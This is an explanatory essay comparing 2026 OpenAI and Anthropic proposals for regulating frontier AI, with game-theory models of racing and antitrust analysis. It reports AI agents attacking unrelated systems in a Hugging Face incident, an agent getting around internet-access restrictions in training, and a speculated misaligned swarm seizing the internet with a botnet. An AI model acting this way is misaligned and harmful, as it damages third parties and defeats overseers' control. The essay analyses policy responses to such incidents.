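In a post for OpenAI on 9 September, Chris Lehane conceded that voluntary commitments were not enough and gave three reasons the company had changed its mind. These were the capabilities of its model Astra, early evidence that AI was speeding up research, and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called for "extreme caution". Lehane reported that AI agents could now do some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. He didn't list the Hugging Face attack among the reasons, but he asked for a law that fitted it almost exactly, requiring companies to notify any organisation whose security their models had broken through during development or testing.

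Lehane wanted Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. They would cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and exempt startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. How strict the rules were would depend on what a model could do. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intended, and show that their safeguards worked. Lehane also asked that the rules not be used to restrict open-weight models, most of which, he wrote, compete on cost and control rather than capability.

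Lehane also contradicted what Altman had told the Senate in 2025. He wrote that OpenAI would seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". He said that if the company couldn't meet a safety standard without slowing down, the standard should come first.

He asked for mandatory rules but didn't explain how they would be enforced. He wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development slows or stops, but he didn't say which agency would decide that a laboratory had missed one, whether the agency could halt a training run, or what penalty a company would face for continuing. Altman had answered each of those questions, at least roughly, in 2023.

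Lehane also said OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, "with or without government support", and that these standards would complement mandatory safeguards rather than replace them.

### 12 September: "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Three days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons.

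The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models were getting better at building the next generation of models. Amodei called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Lehane had just written that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". They disagree less than their words suggest, because Lehane meant AI systems that drive successive generations by themselves, while Amodei meant the earlier stage at which AI does a growing share of the work. A law that banned only the fully autonomous kind would therefore not restrict the present acceleration.

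His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no estimate of how likely this was. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he thought every developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

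Amodei now favoured slowing down, though he still thought the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause had made little sense at the time. He argued that developers could now make better use of the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough that researchers can learn from their misbehaviour. If slowing down gave researchers even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, developers need fairly dangerous models to learn how to make safe ones, so "pacing" did not mean stopping, and Amodei said explicitly that training would continue.

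The plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside assessors, such as the research organisation METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps to its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
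- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because rivals who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

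Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of the others. Amodei called this step the key to making any promise about pacing verifiable. Anthropic had made the same concession in 2024, when it wrote that outsiders couldn't check whether a developer followed its own framework, but this time it also proposed a remedy. Amodei thought law would work better than agreement. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he wrote that regulating all American frontier companies was the most effective method because it would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

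Altman replied within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he said, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, and he supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI committed to giving evaluators access, and that Elon Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them.

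The plan's four prominent supporters, including Amodei, all came from companies that compete directly at the frontier. But agreeing that "we" need to slow down commits a company to little while nobody has said by how much. Of the replies, only OpenAI's promise about evaluators was specific enough to check later. The plan's second step also needed government support, and President Trump refused the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September, the developers signed the voluntary White House Accord.

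### 30 November: Amodei's five principles

By late November, Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Amodei was now writing for legislators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI.

He still rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This commitment is also voluntary, and Anthropic had rewritten its safety framework in February.

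Under the first principle, a company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents. Anthropic had previously asked for assessments of models on commercial release. The second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or by third parties they license. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying the government should be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials couldn't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

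This closes the gap in the June proposal. OpenAI was still testing the model behind the Hugging Face attack and had not released it, so a power to block releases would not have prevented the attack.

The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory at every frontier company. Early experience with voluntary evaluators suggests that a law would have to settle how much they can see. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced nearly twice as fast over the past year, mostly because the company used its own AI, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, citing TechCrunch. The finding supports Amodei's claim about acceleration. The withheld evidence suggests that "employee-like access" gives evaluators less than senior employees see, and the company decides how much less while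 the arrangement remains voluntary.

The fourth is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei distinguished AI that helps people build AI from full recursive self-improvement, in which a system builds its successor without human involvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models. It could use the new model for safety work in the meantime, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

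The rule would delay the extra acceleration from each new model, but a company could presumably keep developing the next one with the help of its older models. Lawmakers would also have to define "significantly greater", because a developer that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the rule.

Under the fifth principle, the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei preferred to do this without capping computing power. A qualified agency, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set capability thresholds, and the government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. He proposed no values for the thresholds. OpenAI's founders had suggested in 2023 that developers might agree among themselves to limit yearly progress, while Amodei proposed a limit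 set by statute.

### What Amodei conceded about self-regulation

Later in the essay, in a passage Stanton quotes, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." He argued that "the defection of one company" would be enough to put the public at risk, however safely Anthropic and most of its rivals behaved. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

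The reason he gave is closer to strength 2, the admission about rivals, although the first sentence alone reads like strength 3, that nobody should take the companies' word. He supposes that Anthropic behaves perfectly and that the danger comes from somebody else. A company that considers its own safety framework excellent could make the same argument. The phrase "as a complete solution" also leaves a role for self-regulation. The case for distrusting Anthropic in particular has to come from his other statements, about the incidents in its own evaluations and the need for evaluators to verify its promises.

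Anthropic had adopted its own waiting period, under which it would not use a new frontier-advancing model for capabilities research until 14 days after training. It had also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Diario TI, Amodei admitted that the waiting period was much less than he was proposing for the law, and he called Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. This is evidence that voluntary measures alone are not enough, though he didn't present it that way.

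Anthropic wants the law to require a 60-day wait but commits to only 14 days itself. The obvious explanation is that a company falls behind if it waits alone but not if its competitors must wait too, which is consistent with what he says about competition. Still, Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of what he estimates safety requires.

He answered the objection that Altman found decisive in 2025, that rules would hand the lead to China. He argued that America could slow its own companies and still stay ahead if it also blocked shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and protected model weights and algorithms from theft. Diario TI reports his estimate that American laboratories are sometimes six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and usually only a few months apart from each other. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up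 between a sixth and a half of that lead if nothing else changed. Because the wait would come again with each big new model, his proposal depends heavily on the export controls working.

### 30 November: OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested two principles. There should be limits on how much more intelligent AI may become than people, which society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers should also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each capability threshold.

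The limits are based on a stronger claim than any in Amodei's five principles. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. On that view, better safety research isn't enough, and they thought society should decide how far beyond people machines should go. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they wrote that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence rather than lose human control over the future to build it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

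They did not say who would hold a developer to the plan. Diario TI describes it as standards that companies agree among themselves, with no specific role for government. The appeal to other laboratories to make their own commitment is a request for another pledge.

OpenAI proposed measuring capability using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Roughly, if a model typically gives a one-in-four chance to the word that comes next, its perplexity is 4. The measure is appealing because it gives a single number that falls steadily as models improve. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure.

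This measure would make a poor legal threshold as it stands. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. So a developer could make a model much more capable by training it to reason, yet leave its perplexity nearly unchanged. OpenAI published its own figures to help establish a shared measure, but they come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

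OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend on whether a developer can still monitor what its models do. Researchers now read the reasoning that a model writes out while it works on a problem. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* describes an interview in which Brockman warned that this reasoning may stop being informative as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

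Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in training in September came at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit reports. Altman went further in the interview, saying that if the world and the companies treated the next four years the way they had treated the last four, it "would be very bad". He was criticizing the whole industry's conduct since ChatGPT, including OpenAI's, though he didn't say what OpenAI had done wrong.

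In his post on X that day, Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. He added that it was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft that week

Hassabis also spoke on 30 November. According to VandeHei and Allen, he endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to "working with governments to get this balance right". Hardly anyone opposes that goal, and the same is true of the one-sentence statement on extinction that he signed in 2023. He didn't concede that his company's commitments were insufficient, and a pact among governments might or might not put duties on developers.

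Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios in the same week that "there is no path forward without regulation". This implies that voluntary measures aren't enough, but he didn't say where they fall short or what rule he wanted, so it counts as an admission of only strength 1. Microsoft had been more precise in 2023, when it asked for licences.

### The proposals side by side

Amodei's plan is more detailed and sets more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Only Anthropic and OpenAI were specific enough in 2026 to compare point by point. The table covers their four main texts from that year.

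| | Anthropic, June | Lehane for OpenAI, 9 September | Amodei, 30 November | OpenAI, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An independent evaluator: a government agency or an authorised private body | Independent assessors, under common federal requirements | Government agencies or third parties they license, plus embedded evaluators | No tester named; developers must show that their safeguards are adequate |
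| Who can block a release | The government | Nobody named | The government | Nobody named |
| Who can block training | Nobody | Nobody named, though governments should set standards for slowing or stopping | The government | Nobody named |
| Developers covered | Models above 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The "handful" of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems | Frontier companies only, with no figures | Frontier developers, with no definition |
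| Waiting period | None | None | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors | None |
| Preemption of state laws | Only by a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal | No explicit position; states should act until Congress does | Federal law as a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas | Not addressed |
| Penalties and liability | Civil penalties that depend on worldwide revenue | Not addressed | Companies that comply can still face lawsuits | Not addressed |

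OpenAI's two texts are hard to read as one policy. In September Lehane said that voluntary commitments were not enough and asked Congress for mandatory rules. In November the company's two most senior leaders proposed limits on the most powerful technology they can imagine, but did not ask Congress for anything. One charitable explanation is that they were writing about the industry's half of the plan, since Lehane had promised work on common standards alongside legislation. But they had good reason to mention legislation, because Amodei had published his legislative proposal the same day and a new Congress was weeks away.

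In one respect, though, Altman and Brockman's standard is stricter than Amodei's. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before it crosses a threshold, so in a case of doubt it would have to wait. Under Amodei's second principle, the government may block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, which seems to leave the government to establish the danger. Who has the burden of proof often decides the result when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for new AI models. A law could combine OpenAI's burden of proof with the government enforcement Anthropic supports, but neither company proposed that.

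Of the four texts, only Anthropic's June proposal gives figures for which companies a law should cover. Everyone agrees that small companies should be exempt, but without figures a company can support a law in general and later argue that it shouldn't be covered, or that a competitor should be. Amodei's November text omits the figures, which is a step back from June, though he called it an early outline.

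Anthropic's position on state laws also shifted. In June the company opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as its own proposal, and said that even then states should keep control of matters such as child safety. In October a draft law from Anthropic that would have overridden state laws came to light, according to Diario TI, which cites TechCrunch. In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The draft could be compatible with the June position if its federal rules were strong enough, but it is much harder to reconcile with the November one.

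Amodei's request on liability could cost his own company money without slowing any rival. He wrote that complying with a safety law should not protect a developer from lawsuits, and that companies should answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Victims could therefore still sue a company that passed every required test but released its model and ignored a danger the tests didn't cover. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the safety rules as an addition to existing tort law, under which people claim damages for wrongful harm. Amodei also rejected the view that lawsuits would be enough without regulation.

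## Why do they say competition defeats voluntary restraint?

Most leaders who admit that voluntary commitments fall short say this is because a company that holds back alone falls behind companies that don't. This is a collective action problem, in which all parties would be better off if everyone held back, but each gains individually by not doing so. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield developed this argument for AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while at OpenAI, three years before ChatGPT was released.

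They argue that competition leads each company to spend less on safety than it would want the whole industry, itself included, to spend. They give three reasons. Careful development takes time and money, because the developer has to test more, study possible misuse, and sometimes give up a lucrative product. Being first is valuable, because a leader can keep its methods secret, win customers who then find it hard to switch, and get chips and researchers before they become scarce. Market pressure does little to discourage carelessness, because buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A promise by one company doesn't change these incentives for its rivals.

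The second step is the weakest, as Askell and her co-authors acknowledge. Latecomers can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think latecomers usually do better. If being first isn't worth much, there is little reason to rush. Askell and her co-authors therefore offered their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios", not as a prediction. But companies face the same pressure even if they only want to stay ahead of each other, especially when the gaps between them are small, as Amodei says they are among American developers.

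### Two companies, and a penalty

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be cautious or to rush. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each company, counting profit, reputation and whatever else its leaders care about.

| | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

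If B is cautious, A gets 3 by being cautious too and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being cautious and 2 by rushing. So whatever B does, A does better by rushing, and the same is true of B. They both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A voluntary pledge doesn't solve this problem. If A promises to be cautious and keeps its word, B gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being cautious, so it rushes. A then gets 1, the worst result in the table.

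Suppose a law now adds an expected penalty of 2 for rushing. The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine worth 8 that a regulator manages to impose one time in four would be enough. Rushing is now worth 2 if the other company is cautious and 0 if it isn't, while caution is still worth 3 and 1. Since caution is better by 1 in either case, both companies are cautious, they get 3 each, and nobody pays the fine. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a law that threatens to punish it.

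With these numbers, any expected penalty above 1 would deter rushing, but a smaller one would not. If the regulator caught only one offender in ten, a fine of 8 would amount to an expected penalty of 0.8, and developers would still gain by rushing. A law with large fines and no inspectors could therefore fail in the same way as a pledge.

The law also has to reach both companies. If B is in a country that doesn't enforce it, B still rushes while the penalty keeps A cautious, and A gets 1, which is no better than being the only company to keep a pledge. This is why the argument about China matters so much to American developers and why Amodei pairs his proposals with export controls.

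### When proof would be enough

The remedy changes if rushing is a little less attractive. Perhaps a company that rushes ahead of a careful rival still runs a serious risk of a disaster that would ruin it too. The numbers might then look like this:

| | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

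A now prefers caution if B is cautious, by 4 to 3, but still prefers to rush if B rushes, by 2 to 1. In this assurance game, each company wants to do what the other does, and both would rather be cautious together. They can still end up rushing, but only because each fears that the other will.

Caution is better for A when the probability that B is cautious, p, is above one half. A gets 4p + 1(1 − p) on average from caution and 3p + 2(1 − p) from rushing. With good enough evidence that B is being cautious, A needs no penalty here. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence would be useless or worse, because A would learn that it could get 4 by rushing.

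Evidence that rivals will be cautious gets harder to supply as the number of companies grows. If a developer has five rivals, and any one of them could defeat its restraint by rushing, the developer needs a better than even chance that all five will be cautious. If their choices are independent, each rival must be about 87% likely to be cautious.

Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make cooperation easier, each of which corresponds to something in these games. High trust raises p. A large shared gain from cooperating raises the payoff for joint caution, and a large shared loss lowers the payoff for joint rushing. Cooperation is also easier if a company that rushes alone gains little and a company that is cautious alone loses little. In the assurance game, raising the lone cautious company's payoff from 1 to 1.5, perhaps because governments prefer to buy from it, lowers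 the confidence it needs from a half to a third.

They suggested four strategies to bring about these conditions: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. OpenAI's later proposals for shared measures and independent assessment fall under oversight.

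### A race with more than two speeds

Companies choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's level of precaution. Teams also feel varying degrees of enmity towards each other, and at full enmity a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

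If two teams know each other's capability and one is 0.2 ahead, the leader can't be too careful, because the follower could then cut its own precautions and win. At full enmity, the leader can take precautions of only 0.2, exactly its lead, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At half the enmity, the follower has less to gain by winning with a dangerous system, so the leader can go up to 0.4 and the chance falls to 60%. In general, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A company with a big lead can therefore be more careful than one that is barely ahead.

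Adding teams can also increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger can also grow when teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The information that helps in the assurance game is of a different kind. Knowing that a rival is careful can make a company more careful, whereas knowing that a rival is just behind gives it a reason to cut corners. The perplexity figures OpenAI plans to publish would show rivals how capable its models are, but not how well it guards them. An evaluator's report on safeguards would come closer to what the companies say they need.

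This simple model assumes a single race, a very large prize for the winner, and teams that can't make agreements. According to *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, it applies to any technology in which the first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and developers can go faster by dropping precautions. If several companies can share the market for years, as they have so far, the pressure to drop precautions should be weaker than in the model.

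### Which game do the companies describe?

OpenAI's leaders mostly describe an assurance game, in which the problem is missing information about rivals. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman complained that they don't know what standards rivals follow, and argued that a laboratory that slows down on its own can't tell whether the others are doing the same, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman also said in an interview that the companies know too little about one another's development practices, Business Today reports.

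On this view, it is less odd that the essay left out an enforcer. If every developer would be careful once it knew the others were, common standards and a shared way of measuring progress could be enough. Their wish to protect cautious laboratories from a competitive disadvantage doesn't show which of the two games they think they are in, because a company that is cautious alone does badly in either.

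Amodei instead worries about the "defection of one company" and about companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. Suppose that A has the payoffs of the assurance game but B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B rushes whatever A does. A would prefer that both be cautious, but it knows B will rush, so it rushes too. Better evidence doesn't help, because it only confirms that A was right to worry. The expected penalty of 2 works on both, because each then prefers caution even if the other rushes. One company like B is therefore enough to make a law necessary in an industry that would otherwise have needed only better evidence, which is why the two companies could disagree about enforcement while agreeing about most of the danger.

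Competition also explains less of Amodei's position on a complete halt than of his position on slowing down. Of his three reasons for rejecting a halt, only the fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first is about rivals. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone relevant joined it. If he wouldn't, competition isn't what prevents him from supporting one.

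These statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. A company that meant to rush would also want its rivals to be cautious, so it would have reason to talk as if it were in an assurance game. The companies' safety frameworks are better evidence.

### What the frameworks say about rivals

When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework on 24 February 2026, it said in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". The previous policy had committed the company to bring its models' risk down to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic dropped that pledge, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

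The 2024 version of the old pledge already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers also disagree about whether earlier "if-then" commitments ever implied that a company would pause alone. But Anthropic's own description of what it gave up is clear, and it said that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" when it withdrew the pledge.

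The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of the industry-wide recommendations used to be Anthropic's unilateral commitments. On its own, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, submit some of those reports to outside reviewers, and publish a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments".

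The difference between what Anthropic plans to do alone and what it recommends for the whole industry is clearest at the threshold for automated research, which it says a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. On its own, Anthropic would log all its critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects and report on the results. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't significantly increase its ability to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The argument should also cover the developer's own employees, up to its chief executive. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing such risks but says it can't guarantee by itself that AI this advanced will be safe.

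An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay development:

- **If it is clearly ahead**, with clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures** and Anthropic has strong evidence of it, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
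- **If a competitor has a better safeguard** that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first case is close to the result in Armstrong's model, where a lead gives a developer room to take precautions. The second is a written version of an assurance game. Neither covers the most likely case, given that American developers are a few months apart, in which several companies are level and at least one is careless. Anthropic has promised no delay in that situation. It also judges for itself which case it is in, using incomplete information. The appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

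Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller account of its reasons in the accompanying announcement, and competition is only one of them. Its tests for biological risk could no longer show that a model was safe, but they didn't show that it was dangerous either, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for later models might also be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security agencies. A company with no rivals would still have had inconclusive tests and safeguards it might not be able to build alone.

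Thomas (2026) goes too far in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* when he says that the competitive structure left Anthropic "no choice". Anthropic itself mentions another option, which was to keep the old structure and define the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Thomas has better support in a remark he quotes from Anthropic, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Admitting that it would no longer promise something was more honest than pretending to keep the promise, but it also left Anthropic with a weaker promise.

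The argument depends on whether one company's restraint makes the world much safer when others don't follow. Suppose it would be catastrophic for both companies to rush, so that in the first table each gets 0 instead of 2 when they do. If A still gets 1 by being cautious while B rushes, A should be cautious even then. Anthropic in effect replies that A's caution wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. That may be true of a biological weapon, since an attacker would use the least protected model. It is less convincing for accidents, since a developer's own agents can break into other people's systems whatever its rivals do, and Anthropic's have done so.

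Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what rivals did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less if only one company applied them. It added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. In April 2025, OpenAI published its clause about adjusting its own requirements when a rival is careless.

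OpenAI's clause lets it weaken its promise if a rival is careless and certain conditions are met. Anthropic starts with a weaker promise and strengthens it if it has a clear lead or its rivals prove careful. A single careless developer is enough to affect either company's commitments, which supports what Amodei says about defection. The clauses are evidence of how the companies expect competition to affect them, but they don't show that it already has. Thomas says that it has, and that OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety testing before release because of competition.

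### Companies that held back anyway

If the industry were an exact prisoner's dilemma, no company would slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks in August on its latest models meant for release. During that time, it strengthened its own research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives one of the costs. Brockman said OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that the slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

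In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run. Altman and Brockman later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted this and that the delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", given how close together the American companies are. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according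 to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its smaller research runs continued, and Amodei admitted they would make up for some of the lost time.

It is hard to check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and nobody outside will see the training start. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the document it filed before its stock market listing. Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the essay can't explain the whole rise, because an index provider was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy its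 shares.

The longest delay either company claims came earlier. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Only Anthropic knows how far ahead it was.

These cases count against the strongest form of the argument, that competition makes restraint impossible, but they are compatible with a milder form, that competition limits how long restraint can last. The measured delays lasted weeks or, at most, a few months, and both companies kept selling products throughout. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week OpenAI's pause became public.

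Some of the restraint may also have been ordinary self-interest. A developer whose agents break into another company faces lawsuits and angry customers, and stolen model weights are a commercial loss, so tighter security would make sense even to a company with no concern for anyone else. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) asks whether the world needs an agreement on the pace of AI to stop an agent escaping from a badly configured test environment. It probably doesn't for that kind of failure. Strict containment, quick reporting of incidents and liability for negligence would do more, and a company that has just suffered a breach has its own reasons to improve containment. The argument about competition is much stronger for work that mainly benefits others, such as months of research into whether a model has hidden aims.

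Il Foglio also defends Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. A commitment is credible if both making it and imitating it require sacrifice, and this one requires a company to spend money and give up confidentiality. In an assurance game, such a signal can lead one company after another to act cautiously, and OpenAI promised the same access within a day. Anthropic's delay of pretraining is a weaker signal because rivals can't observe it. A company that wanted others to follow its delay would have to let someone verify the dates.

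### Why they can't simply agree to slow down

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma could sign a contract to be cautious, with penalties for breaking it, but American competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some kinds as illegal whatever their benefits, including price fixing and agreements between competitors to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a contract, warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output.

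Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, so much depends on how the companies draw up the agreement. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it doesn't slow development. Amodei has suggested shared limits on computing power, on the structure of training runs, or on using AI to improve AI, and each of these raises separate problems.

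Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. A professional society had banned its engineers from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. Congress has made some, including a law that protects joint research, but Holland & Knight consider that protection only partial.

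Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to the remedy for an assurance game. A company that voluntarily admits evaluators or publishes its safety practices hasn't made an agreement with a competitor, and Holland & Knight note that embedded evaluators don't require coordination. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrain trade, so rivals can jointly ask Congress for a limit on the pace of development that they couldn't set among themselves without legal risk.

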